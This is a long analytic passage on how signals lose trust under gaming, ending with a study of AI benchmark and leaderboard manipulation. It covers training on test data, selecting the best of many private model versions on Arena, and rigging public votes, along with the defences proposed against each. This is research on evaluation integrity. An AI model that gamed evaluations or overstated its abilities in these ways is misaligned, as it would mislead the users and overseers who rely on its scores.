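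Competition between senders may be one thing that undermines trust. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), two senders with private interests sent messages to the same receiver simultaneously. The senders exaggerated more and more over time, and communication broke down. This is the clearest laboratory support here for the view that trust breaks down, and it comes from a setting with rival senders, as on a leaderboard.

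### Promises that bind only sometimes

The central bank example predicted that an audience would stop listening once the bank's credibility fell below a threshold. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) tested a similar game on 384 students at New York University. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly, while the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

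The sender first announced a plan for what to say about each colour. After seeing the ball, the sender could secretly change the plan, but the computer used the announced version 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the time, depending on the group. This percentage corresponds to the bank's credibility. The receiver starts with a one-third chance of red and should guess red if a message raises that chance to at least one half. The tolerable lying rate is therefore one half, and messages should become worthless if credibility is below 50 per cent.

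In some groups, senders could say anything. In others, they could withhold the ball's colour but not lie about it. The table shows how informative the messages were, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of a receiver who applied Bayes' rule correctly.

| Credibility | Free to lie: theory | Free to lie: observed | Free only to withhold: theory | Free only to withhold: observed |
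|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The groups that were free to lie behaved much as the breakdown account predicts. At 80 per cent credibility, the announced plans were fairly informative (0.43), but the messages senders chose after seeing the ball were almost uninformative (0.02). Receivers seemed to expect this, since their guesses depended strongly on the announced plan at 100 per cent credibility but hardly at all at 20 per cent. No group had a credibility between 20 and 80 per cent, so the experiment can't show whether trust collapses suddenly at 50 per cent.

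With full commitment (the last row), messages were more than twice as informative when lying was banned. In theory the ban should make no difference, because a sender can be just as selective by staying silent. The gap was even wider in the receivers' guesses, whose correlation with the colour was 0.68 under the ban and 0.22 without it. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who didn't see how to use a binding plan to their advantage. These senders behaved as if they had no commitment, so they revealed everything under the ban and lied without it. Professional senders might learn to use silence better than students did, which would shrink the benefit of banning false statements.

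### Who discounts stock tips

Stock analysts publish recommendations on a five-point scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Some work for banks that also sell new shares for the companies they rate, and these affiliated analysts have an extra reason to be positive. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) matched recommendations with trades on the New York Stock Exchange, mainly from 1994 to 2001. They treated trades below $20,000 as made by individuals and trades above $50,000 as made by institutions.

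Fewer than 5 per cent of the recommendations were to sell, and affiliated analysts' ratings were about a quarter of a point higher than other analysts'. Large investors discounted almost exactly as the theory predicts, treating each positive or neutral recommendation as one grade lower. They bought when unaffiliated analysts recommended "strong buy", did nothing on "buy" and sold on "hold". They discounted positive recommendations from affiliated analysts further.

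Small investors took analysts' recommendations literally. They bought on "buy", did nothing on "hold" and ignored affiliation when the advice was positive. They reacted to "buy" about ten times as strongly as large investors. Someone who followed affiliated analysts' advice literally would have trailed the market by 17.8 per cent over a year, compared with 4.5 per cent for unaffiliated analysts' advice. Mikhail, Walther and Willis (2007) found that large traders made money by trading after analysts revised their recommendations, while small traders lost money.

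Individual investors may find it hard to learn which analysts are affiliated. But Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out that this doesn't explain why those investors took "hold" at face value, since anyone who followed recommendations could see that analysts almost never said "sell".

So whether gaming "settles and is discounted" depends on the investors, as in the earlier model with credulous readers, and credulous investors also keep inflated recommendations profitable. Later work by Malmendier and Shanthikumar suggests that analysts adjusted to their audiences. Affiliated analysts gave more positive recommendations than others but less positive earnings forecasts, which matter more to large investors. Competition didn't reduce the bias either, since affiliated analysts inflated their recommendations more when more analysts covered a stock.

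### Hotels with more to lose

The best evidence that senders cheat less when they have more to lose comes from hotels. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compares hotel reviews on Expedia, which accepts them only from its customers, with those on TripAdvisor, where anyone can post and faking is therefore easier. A hotel that deserves its praise should do well on both sites. If one kind of hotel does unusually well on TripAdvisor alone, fake reviews are a likely reason.

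The researchers expected independent hotels whose owners have only one property to fake the most reviews, and chain hotels whose owners have several to fake the fewest. An owner with ten hotels who fakes reviews for one of them risks the reputation of all ten. The working paper covered about half a million reviews of 3,082 hotels, according to PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor responds to a provocative study of bogus online reviews*.

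Mayzlin and colleagues found, as expected, that the hotels with the most to gain from faking had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. These hotels' neighbours also had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, which suggests that some owners were posting fake bad reviews of their competitors, something a hotel's own good reputation does not protect it from.

This supports the claim that senders with more to lose hold back, but only as a comparison between groups. Nobody observed who wrote the reviews, and chain hotels may fake some too. The study also can't show how much of the difference comes from having more to lose. *Some hotels are more likely to collect fake reviews* explains that owner-operated hotels also have more to gain, because they are more vulnerable to financial ups and downs, and that they are less likely to punish staff for posting fakes.

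Analysts show a similar pattern. Those at firms that never sold new shares gave the least positive ratings, about 0.3 points below affiliated analysts. Between late 1993 and 2002, analysts whose banks had recently handled a company's share issue gave only 154 recommendations to sell. They gave 69 of these in 2002, after the press and regulators had begun to look into analysts' conflicts of interest. Morgan Stanley, which was trying to repair its analysts' reputation, accounted for 22 of them. The threat to their reputation made these analysts more honest, but only after the conflict had become a public scandal.

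### When stricter checks encourage gaming

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. The company issuing a security usually pays for the rating and supplies much of the information behind it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave high ratings to mortgage-backed securities that later failed, and many commentators blamed the fees, which gave agencies little reason to look closely. An issuer can also approach several agencies and publish only the best rating.

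Cohn, Rajan and Strobl (2024), in *Credit Ratings*, modelled issuers with bad securities who can manipulate what a rating agency sees. Stricter screening makes manipulation less likely to work, but it also makes a high rating more valuable, because fewer bad securities get one. If the second effect is stronger, stricter screening leads issuers to manipulate more.

A numerical example shows both effects. Suppose half of all securities are good and worth 1 to investors, and the rest are bad and worth −1. Investors buy only highly rated securities and pay their average value. Good securities always get a high rating. The issuer of a bad one chooses a manipulation intensity *m* between 0 and 1, at a cost of 0.1*m*², and gets a high rating with probability *m*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the strictness of screening. Ignoring the agency's fee, the issuer raises *m* until the marginal cost, 0.2*m*, equals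 (1 − *s*) times the price.

| Strictness of screening (*s*) | Manipulation (*m*) | Bad securities that get a high rating | Price of a highly rated security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 74% | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 63% | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 46% | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 21% | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 5% | 0.91 |

Moderate screening encourages manipulation and only strict screening deters it, but ratings become more accurate as screening gets stricter. A regulator who counted attempts to cheat would conclude that moderate screening had made matters worse, even though it had reduced the number of bad securities with high ratings.

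Ratings can become less accurate in better times. With *s* at 0.5, if the share of good securities rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the share of all securities that are bad but highly rated rises from 15 to 23 per cent, because investors pay more for a high rating when most securities that have one are good. The model contains no data, so it can't show how much this mattered before 2008, but it describes how a boom could have made investors more trusting and manipulation more profitable.

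In a two-period version of the model, stricter screening can increase errors at first. Some issuers are honest, and a dishonest issuer wants to seem honest so that it can sell again. If it expects strict screening next time too, a reputation for honesty is worth less to it, so it has less reason to act honestly now. A reform that works in the long run could therefore appear to fail in its first years.

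The failures of 2008 resemble the breakdown account in one respect, because credit ratings were influential until shortly before they proved badly wrong. But trust in ratings didn't disappear for good. Investors still depend on them to evaluate trillions of dollars of securities, according to Cohn and colleagues. This continued trust is only weak evidence that the ratings are now useful.

### Building the discount into the rule

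The field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues shows how an audience can discount a signal before people start gaming it. High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the standard rule for identifying them gave weight to both. People can easily change how much they text, but calls are harder to fake, so the manipulation-resistant rule cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters and the weight on outgoing calls by only about an eighth.

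The researchers compared the two kinds of rule on income, intelligence and phone activity. When participants could see the rule, the typical error was $4.93 for the standard rules and $4.31 for the resistant ones, with average payments of about $3. When the rules were secret, the errors were $4.00 and $3.80. The earlier figure of 8 per cent compares the published resistant rules with the secret standard ones. The resistant rules' error was about 13 per cent higher when they were published than when they were secret, so they reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

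These comparisons rest on only 216 to 252 weekly results per group, and phone use was a poor predictor of income in the first place, explaining about 2 per cent of the variance. The measured differences in gaming ability may matter more for the theory, because in Frankel and Kartik's model this kind of variation makes a score less informative. A participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found the rule 2.5 times as easy to game as one at the 10th.

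The study also suggests a cheaper way to estimate how easily people can fake each habit. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to predict how participants would respond to payments. The difficulty of faking implied by their predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty, although they underestimated it. A leaderboard's operators could ask engineers who tune models which parts of a benchmark are easiest to game.

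### Experts and rare disasters

Large investors discounted analysts' advice well, but they had unusually good conditions for learning how. They did this work full time, saw thousands of recommendations and could soon compare them with share prices. A company that tests AI models on its own tasks is in a similar position and can probably learn how much a benchmark score overstates a model's ability.

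Expertise helps less when failures are rare or come all at once. The buyers of mortgage-backed securities were mostly professionals too, but they had little experience of how such securities perform in a severe housing slump. Experts who read AI risk assessments would have even less experience to draw on. Cai and Wang's students learned the truth after every round and still hadn't found the right discount after 31 rounds, whereas 31 false risk assessments in a row could easily pass without a disaster to show that they were false.

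Banning false statements and measuring how easily senders can fake each part of a signal look more promising for such cases, because neither requires the audience to wait for a disaster. Someone would still have to check the statements, as the computer did for the students in New York. The senders in both experiments were also playing for only a few dollars, while a developer that wants to release a model may have billions at stake.

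## Whether leaderboard rules can make gaming unprofitable

Leaderboard operators have little control over what a high rank is worth to a developer, but they choose the test and the scoring rule. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) asked whether better rules could leave developers with no reason to game the ranking.

### A race for the next rank

In the paper's game, each developer has an AI model of fixed quality. The developers know the quality of one another's models, but the leaderboard's operator doesn't. Each developer decides how much extra training to give its model on material that resembles the test. This training costs money and raises the score, with diminishing returns. It doesn't improve the model's underlying quality, so all of it counts as gaming. The reward depends only on rank.

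Chen and colleagues looked for a pure equilibrium, in which every developer settles on one amount of training instead of choosing at random. They proved that no developer games the leaderboard in any such equilibrium. The ranking has to match the models' quality, because a better model can reach any given score with less training. The weakest model therefore comes last, so its developer has no reason to train. The developer of the second-weakest model can then stay ahead without training, so it doesn't train either. The same reasoning applies to each model up to first place.

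If nobody trains for the test, the only remaining temptation is to train just enough to pass the next model. The equilibrium therefore exists only if, for every pair of neighbours,

cost of overtaking the next model ≥ reward gap between the two ranks.

Suppose the top three ranks are worth 10, 6 and 5, and overtaking a neighbour costs 3. The developer in third place stays put, because second place is worth only 1 more. The developer in second place would try to overtake the leader, because first place is worth 4 more. The leader would then have a reason to train too, and no set of fixed choices is stable.

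Large gaps between rewards encourage this race, and so do small differences between models, which make overtaking easy. The theorem implies that flat rewards discourage it, since they leave little to gain by moving up, although two passages in the paper attribute the race to flat rewards. Chen and colleagues expect the problem to be worst on tests so easy or so hard that the models' scores bunch together.

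### Gaming that never settles

The theorem rules out only pure equilibria, in which each developer sticks to one strategy. Developers can also vary their training unpredictably, as the enemy in Sobel's model varies between lying and telling the truth, and the amount of gaming may then fluctuate within limits.

Suppose two developers compete for first place, which is worth 10 more than second. The developer of the weaker model must spend 4 on extra training to draw level, after which each unit of spending raises either score by the same amount. Neither developer will spend more than 10. In equilibrium, each does no extra training 40 per cent of the time. When the developer of the weaker model does train, it spends between 4 and 10. Its rival spends up to 6 when it trains. The next table shows what happens as drawing level becomes more expensive.

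| Cost of drawing level | Chance that a developer does no extra training | Average total spending | How often the weaker model comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 49.5% |
| 4 | 40% | 6 | 42% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 18% |
| 10 or more | 100% | 0 | Never |

The value of the prizes also limits spending when there are more developers. Any developer can spend nothing and accept last place, so their total spending can't on average exceed the combined extra value of the higher ranks over last place. But this limit doesn't protect the ranking, since the order of the two models in the first row is still close to random.

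Chen and colleagues' model has fixed prizes and no audience that can withdraw its trust, so first place stays just as valuable even if the ranking becomes meaningless. To see what difference an audience could make, suppose that first place is worth an extra 10 if the ranking is always right and nothing extra if it is right half the time, with the value rising in proportion in between. If drawing level costs 4, the prize then falls to 5.4 and average total spending drops from 6 to 1.4. The better model comes first 77 per cent of the time, up from 58 per cent.

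Readers' distrust can therefore restrain gaming even if no developer cares about its reputation, but only if readers know how often the ranking is wrong. It doesn't stop gaming altogether. When drawing level costs only 0.5, spending falls from 9.5 to 0.9, but the ranking is still right only 57 per cent of the time.

### The same training for everyone

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the operator gives every model the same training on the task before testing it. Additional training helps less and less, so a developer then has to do far more of it to gain a rank.

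Researchers estimated how much extra training it would take to change a model's rank on Winogrande, a test in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. They trained five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, and used size as a stand-in for quality. With no common training, 18 extra steps of eight examples each were enough to change a rank. After 3,000 steps of common training, it would take at least 384,668 extra steps, or about three million examples.

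The operator may need to do very little training. Chen and colleagues estimate that if moving up a rank were worth the cost of 1,000 training steps to a developer, about four common steps would remove the incentive to game, even for the pair of models whose order is hardest to secure. By the reasoning behind the last table, common training that makes overtaking more expensive should still reduce gaming even if it falls short of the threshold.

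The researchers extrapolated the figure of 384,668 from curves fitted to runs of 3,000 steps, less than a hundredth of that length. The five models also differ greatly in size. On another test, HellaSwag, extra training could never bring a smaller model level with a larger one, so there was no gaming to deter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that competing models are usually closer in quality than these. Overtaking a rival would then take less extra training, and the operator would have to do more common training to deter it.

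The procedure also changes what the test measures, since a model that learns quickly from the common training may outrank one that was better without it. The operator needs enough computing power to train every entrant, and permission to do so, which developers of closed models may not give. The procedure would be difficult to apply to Arena because its voters set their own tasks.

### When everyone cheats to the same degree

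*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, includes a game-theoretic model in which gaming settles at a steady level. Developers choose how much to contaminate their training data with material from the benchmark. Their gain depends on how much more contamination they use than their rivals do on average. Contamination also has a fixed cost, makes the language model somewhat worse at other things, and may lead to detection and a penalty.

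For example, let *c* be a developer's contamination on a scale from 0 to 1, let the chance of detection be *c*², and let the penalty be 4. A developer that contaminates its data might then receive

3 × (*c* − rivals' average) − *c* − 4*c*² − 0.1.

A developer can't change its rivals' average, so that term doesn't affect its choice. Its best level is 0.25, where the gain from a little more contamination equals the increase in the expected penalty. Every developer chooses 0.25, so none gains an advantage over the others. Each ends up 0.6 worse off than if they had all abstained, and detection catches only about 6 per cent of them.

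A heavier penalty reduces contamination gradually at first. At a penalty of 10, the best level is 0.1, and the gain equals the fixed cost of 0.1. Above 10, every developer abstains. In this model, developers either all abstain or all contaminate to the same level, and a small change in the penalty can switch them.

This result differs from Chen and colleagues' because the rewards differ. Here, a little more contamination brings a little more reward, whereas on a leaderboard a tiny improvement in score can win a whole rank. Equal contamination would also be fairly harmless to readers if it raised every score by the same amount.

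Godey and colleagues think the gains from contamination probably outweigh its drawbacks at present. They decided not to remove benchmark material from their own data, partly because they expected comparisons with models whose developers hadn't removed it either.

Developers can also contaminate their data by accident. Godey and colleagues hid sample questions from three benchmarks among 100,000 documents and ran several filters that developers use to select high-quality text. One filter ranked every question from two of the benchmarks in the top 5 per cent. A developer that kept only the top 5 per cent would make any leaked questions about twenty times as common in its data. Finding test questions in a training set is therefore weak evidence of cheating, which makes a heavy penalty harder to justify.

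### Keeping the test secret

Common training can't help with abilities that the test leaves out. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to the public. If the operator publishes a fixed test, the developer has no reason to work on anything outside it. The paper proves that no fixed test can guarantee the best result for the public in this situation.

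An operator that draws its tasks at random from a hidden collection can do better, because the developer has to prepare for anything it thinks might come up. Suppose all the operator's tasks are in English, but the developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the test will be in another language. The developer then gives other languages 30 per cent of the weight in its training.

This works only while the developer overestimates what the operator knows, and the developer learns more from every round of testing. In the reputation models, repeated dealings gave senders a reason to be honest, but here they help the developer work out what it can safely neglect.

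The operator can slow this down by using fewer tasks per round. Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit on the public's loss that grows with the number of tasks revealed so far. With 400 possible tasks, the limit reaches 44 per cent of its maximum after ten rounds if the operator reveals 32 tasks per round, but only 9 per cent if it reveals four. However, when the operator draws from a large collection, a score based on four tasks has about eight times the variance of one based on 32, so the ranking would fluctuate more.

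A better solution is to keep adding tasks that cover the gaps, for example by following up users' reports of failures. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and an operator that at first could test only four of eight skills. The public's loss kept growing if the operator never corrected its selection of tasks, but rose for a while and then shrank if it did. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and update them rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default.

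Their model has only one developer, so it doesn't show whether secrecy would reduce gaming when developers compete for rank. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test for errors or favouritism, so they have to trust the operator instead of the developers.

### When routine work becomes cheap

The models so far treat test preparation as separate from real improvement. In *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026), contestants choose between two kinds of effort, and the judges see only the final score. Creative effort, such as designing a new method, works better for more able people. Routine effort, such as trying out many standard settings, works equally well for everyone, and AI makes it more productive.

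In a simplified example of how AI affects such a contest, two contestants each have 25 hours to divide between creative and routine work. An hour of creative work adds 1 point for the abler contestant and half a point for the other. For either contestant, routine work adds 4 points multiplied by the strength of the available AI and by the square root of the hours spent on it. Each contestant divides their time to get the highest score they can.

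| Strength of AI | Abler contestant's score | Less able contestant's score | Creative hours (abler, less able) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 20.5 | 21, 9 |
| 2 | 41 | 40 | 9, 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 0, 0 |

As AI improves, both scores rise. By the last row, neither contestant does any creative work and their scores are equal. Qiu and colleagues prove that their full model ends in the same kind of pooling once AI is strong enough. At intermediate levels of AI strength, only the less able contestants are indistinguishable from one another.

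They suggest setting tasks in which creative work counts for more, such as diagnosing a fault in an unfamiliar system. But they assume AI helps only with routine work. If it also replaces human judgement on harder tasks, redesigning the test may only postpone pooling.

Their evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. They used a language model to count creative and routine techniques in nearly 1,500 scripts that contestants made public, from 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021. The average script contained about 13 routine techniques and one creative one. Experts used 1.87 creative techniques on average, and everyone else used 0.85. Within the same contest, the gap was smaller, at about 0.4, and experts did not clearly differ from others in their use of routine techniques.

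Experts also scored 3.6 percentage points higher, so the scores reflected ability. This fits the model's prediction for weak AI, but the contests all took place before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether scores stop distinguishing people when AI is strong. The measure of creativity is also rough. When a more capable language model checked the techniques that the first had labelled creative, the two models' labels matched for only 63 per cent of them. Qiu and colleagues used the more capable model's labels where the two differed.

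### Do steeper rewards help or hurt?

Qiu and colleagues recommend steeper rewards to reduce gaming, whereas Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that large gaps between ranks encourage it. To explain steepness, Qiu and colleagues compare prizes of 6, 5, 4 and 3 with prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0, which have gaps at least as large at every step. In Chen and colleagues' model, if overtaking a neighbour costs 1.5, nobody games under the first set of prizes. Under the second, the developers in second and fourth place both have a reason to overtake, so there is no longer an equilibrium without gaming.

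The results differ mainly because quality is fixed in Chen and colleagues' model, so a bigger prize can only lead to more gaming, while Qiu and colleagues' contestants can also respond with creative work. For the less able contestant from the last example, with AI at strength 1, routine work is the best use of time for the first 16 hours. If the prize justifies only nine hours of work, all nine are routine. If a steeper prize justifies 25 hours, the remaining nine go into creative work.

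The two papers also define gaming differently. For Qiu and colleagues, contestants are gaming if competition makes them do more routine work but no more creative work than they would have done without a contest. By that definition, the contestant in the example stops gaming when the prize gets steeper, even though their routine work has risen from nine hours to 16. Chen and colleagues would count all 16 hours as gaming. So Qiu and colleagues' finding that steeper rewards leave fewer people gaming doesn't mean that contestants do less routine work to raise their scores.

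A third difference is that Qiu and colleagues' contestants don't know one another's ability, and luck affects their scores. A little extra effort therefore only slightly improves the chance of a higher rank, whereas in Chen and colleagues' model it can guarantee that rank. This explains why Qiu and colleagues find a stable equilibrium at all.

Chen and colleagues' assumptions seem to better fit the last weeks before a release, when a developer can still prepare its model for a test but has little time to improve it. Over a year or more, developers can respond to a valuable prize with real improvements, as Qiu and colleagues assume. Qiu and colleagues' recommendation of steeper prizes rests on theory, because their main tests on the Kaggle data don't examine whether such prizes reduced gaming.

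### How many tests a developer has to rig

An operator that can't change the rewards may still be able to make overtaking harder by choosing how to combine results. Many benchmarks consist of dozens of datasets, each testing a different subject or task. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of these datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place.

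They treat a benchmark as an election in which the datasets vote on the models, and training on a dataset is like bribing a voter. They compared four ways of counting the votes. The first two rank models by average score and by median score. The third uses the mean win rate, which is the share of rival models that a model matches or beats, averaged over the datasets. The fourth, pairwise majority, requires the winner to match or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets.

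The table shows how many datasets the developer of a typical model would need on two benchmarks. The MMLU figures cover 22 models, and the BIG-Bench Hard figures cover 4,507.

| Scoring rule | MMLU (57 datasets) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Average scores are easy to rig when the models are close together. Suppose a leader scores 75 on each of ten datasets and a challenger scores 70. If the challenger's developer trains it on two of the datasets and it gets perfect scores on them, its average rises to 76 and it takes first place. Now suppose the leaderboard ranks models by their average win rate, the share of rivals each model beats on a dataset. The leader beats 95 per cent of its rivals on each dataset and the challenger beats half. A perfect score can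 add at most 50 points to the challenger's win rate on a dataset, however far it outscores the other models. If overtaking the leader also lowers the leader's win rate on that dataset by 5 points, the developer needs to train on nine of the ten datasets to take first place.

A typical model is far from first place, so the models near the top matter more. On MMLU, when models were ranked by average score, three of the 22 could take first place by training on five or fewer datasets, and one of those three was already first. When they were ranked by mean win rate, only the existing leader could.

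Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a dataset produces a perfect score and does no harm elsewhere, which makes rigging look easier than it is. But they measure the difficulty of rigging by the number of datasets, and a developer that has already collected the test questions may spend little more to train on 45 datasets than on 16. Contaminating more datasets may make detection more likely, though. They also prove that finding the smallest set of datasets to rig can be extremely hard in principle when the operator uses win rates, but this offers little protection in practice because standard software solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks.

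Under the mean win rate, a model's rank depends on which other models are in the comparison. Two models can change places when a third joins, even if their scores stay the same, so a developer might be able to influence the ranking by entering extra models. The HELM project, whose MMLU results Gordienko and colleagues used, originally ranked models by mean win rate. It chose average scores for a newer leaderboard in 2025, partly because a model's mean win rate depends on the other entrants.

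## What gaming has done to trust in AI leaderboards

In April 2025, two disclosures gave people good reason to doubt the rankings on Arena, then known as Chatbot Arena. The first was that Meta had entered a version of its new model that differed from the one it released. Later that month, researchers showed that a few large developers had been testing many versions in private and publishing only the best. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores.

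### The Llama that Meta didn't release

Anyone can download Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but the version on Arena was an experimental one that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted on Willison's blog, Arena's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They published the results of more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and promised to update their rules.

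*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a January 2026 interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to LeCun, the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

This kind of selection can mislead even if every score is real. Suppose one version of a model scores 80 on conversation and 60 on coding, and another scores 60 and 80. A developer that reports the better score on each test can advertise 80 on both, but either version it releases to customers will average 70.

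The case counts against the idea that reputation restrains gaming. Meta went ahead even though it would need the same audience again and was likely to be caught, since anyone could download the released model and compare it with the one on Arena. Developers that don't publish their models run less risk of being caught, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the version on a leaderboard is the one they are paying for.

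### Choosing the best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that Arena let some developers test several versions of a model anonymously, with no obligation to publish the scores. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

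To test how much developers can gain from private testing, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a developer that could choose which score to publish would pick the higher one. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

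If 27 identical copies of a model each have a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be roughly 20 points too high. If the versions also differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner will score about 45 points above the average version. About 36 of those points reflect a real advantage with Arena's voters, and nine are luck. New votes will gradually remove the nine points but not the 36, even if the features that voters like are of no use to the developer's customers.

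The size of the gain is less clear from Singh and colleagues' own simulations. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Large developers also got more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the prompts that users typed into Arena and Google received 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 per cent. Private versions add to a developer's share, and Arena also showed some developers' models far more often than others. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of comparisons, compared with at most 3.3 per cent for a model from the startup Reka.

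A developer can train on these prompts. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on an automated test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model improved little on other tasks. Unequal access to data creates differences in gaming ability, in the terms of Frankel and Kartik's model, so readers can't correct for gaming by subtracting the same amount from every score.

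Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models are on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. They disclosed this in the paper and said they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of their models less often than bigger rivals' models.

### What the operators said and did

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* thanked the researchers and promised improvements. But it also said that LMArena's policy on pre-release testing had been public since March 2024, and it disputed the claim that Arena data could improve performance by 112 per cent. That figure is the relative rise in win rate on ArenaHard. Scores on ArenaHard and Arena normally have a correlation of 98.6 per cent, but that doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much on Arena itself.

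The dispute over whether the policy was public matters for the theory because readers who know that developers publish the best of several versions can correct for it, at least roughly. They would still need to know how many versions each developer tested, since the best of 27 needs a bigger correction than the best of two.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, which would let readers make the correction themselves. They also asked Arena to limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions at a time, such as three, to show models more evenly, and to list all the models it removes. By their count, Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

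Arena has since made its workings easier to inspect by releasing the code behind its rankings in December 2025 and the full history of its leaderboards in April 2026. In July it added a ranking that considers factual accuracy as well as votes, so developers gain less from pleasing voters with confident mistakes. None of these changes prevents a developer from choosing its best private version.

### How far voters could move a ranking

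Outsiders as well as developers can game a leaderboard that depends on public votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a 2025 paper with co-authors from Arena, warned that such rankings can be manipulated unless operators block automated voting and take other precautions.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested three kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. In the first, voters choose whichever answer helps a favoured model, even when comparing two of its rivals. In the second, someone enters extra models that take more wins from the favoured model's rivals than from the model itself. In the third, users ask the kinds of questions the favoured model handles well, then vote honestly.

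| Manipulation | Largest rise in rank | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes | 20 places | Verify voters and look for those whose votes keep helping one model |
| Extra models | 15 places | Limit similar entries and give more weight to wins by strong models |
| Slanted questions | 15 places | Group similar questions and give each group equal weight |
| Extra models and slanted questions together | 45 places | Combine the last two defences |

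Most models moved much less than this. Adding extra models, for example, typically raised a model by one to seven places. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 manipulated votes or questions, about a tenth of the data. Many models needed fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes to gain two or three places.

The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, and two per cent of that would be over 100,000, so manipulating it would take a large organised effort. Arena's specialised leaderboards have far fewer votes and are easier targets. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues didn't test this on the live site, so their results show that manipulation is possible but aren't evidence that anyone has done it.

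The defences are only partly effective. Giving more weight to wins by strong models reduced the largest gain from extra entries to eight places, from 15, but slightly increased the average gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Slanted questions may be the hardest to police, because every vote is sincere and users have done nothing obviously wrong by asking about their favourite subject on a leaderboard that invites any question.

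Reputation can't restrain anonymous voters from gaming a leaderboard, because they have no reputation at stake. A developer might hold back from manipulating votes for fear of exposure, while its fans or shareholders do it on the developer's behalf.

### What Arena's valuation shows

The two disclosures do not seem to have deterred investors. Arena raised $100 million shortly afterwards, in May 2025. By January 2026 its valuation had tripled to $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and in October it reached $3.1 billion.

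This is good evidence against a complete collapse of trust. If everyone ignored the rankings, developers would have little reason to compete for them and investors little reason to expect growth. But a higher valuation doesn't mean that people trust the scores more. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, Arena's annualized revenue rose from $30 million at the January round to more than $100 million. Investors therefore valued the company at about 57 times its revenue in January and at most 31 times in October, so revenue growth is more than enough to explain the higher valuation.

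Those sales come from detailed evaluations, which IT之家 reports Arena has sold to AI developers and other companies since September 2025. Felicis, an investment firm that led the January round, says the world's leading developers use them. A developer might buy an evaluation to climb the public ranking, which is worthwhile only if people believe the ranking, or to find out what users dislike about its model, which is useful either way. The revenue figures don't show how much of the money was spent for each purpose.

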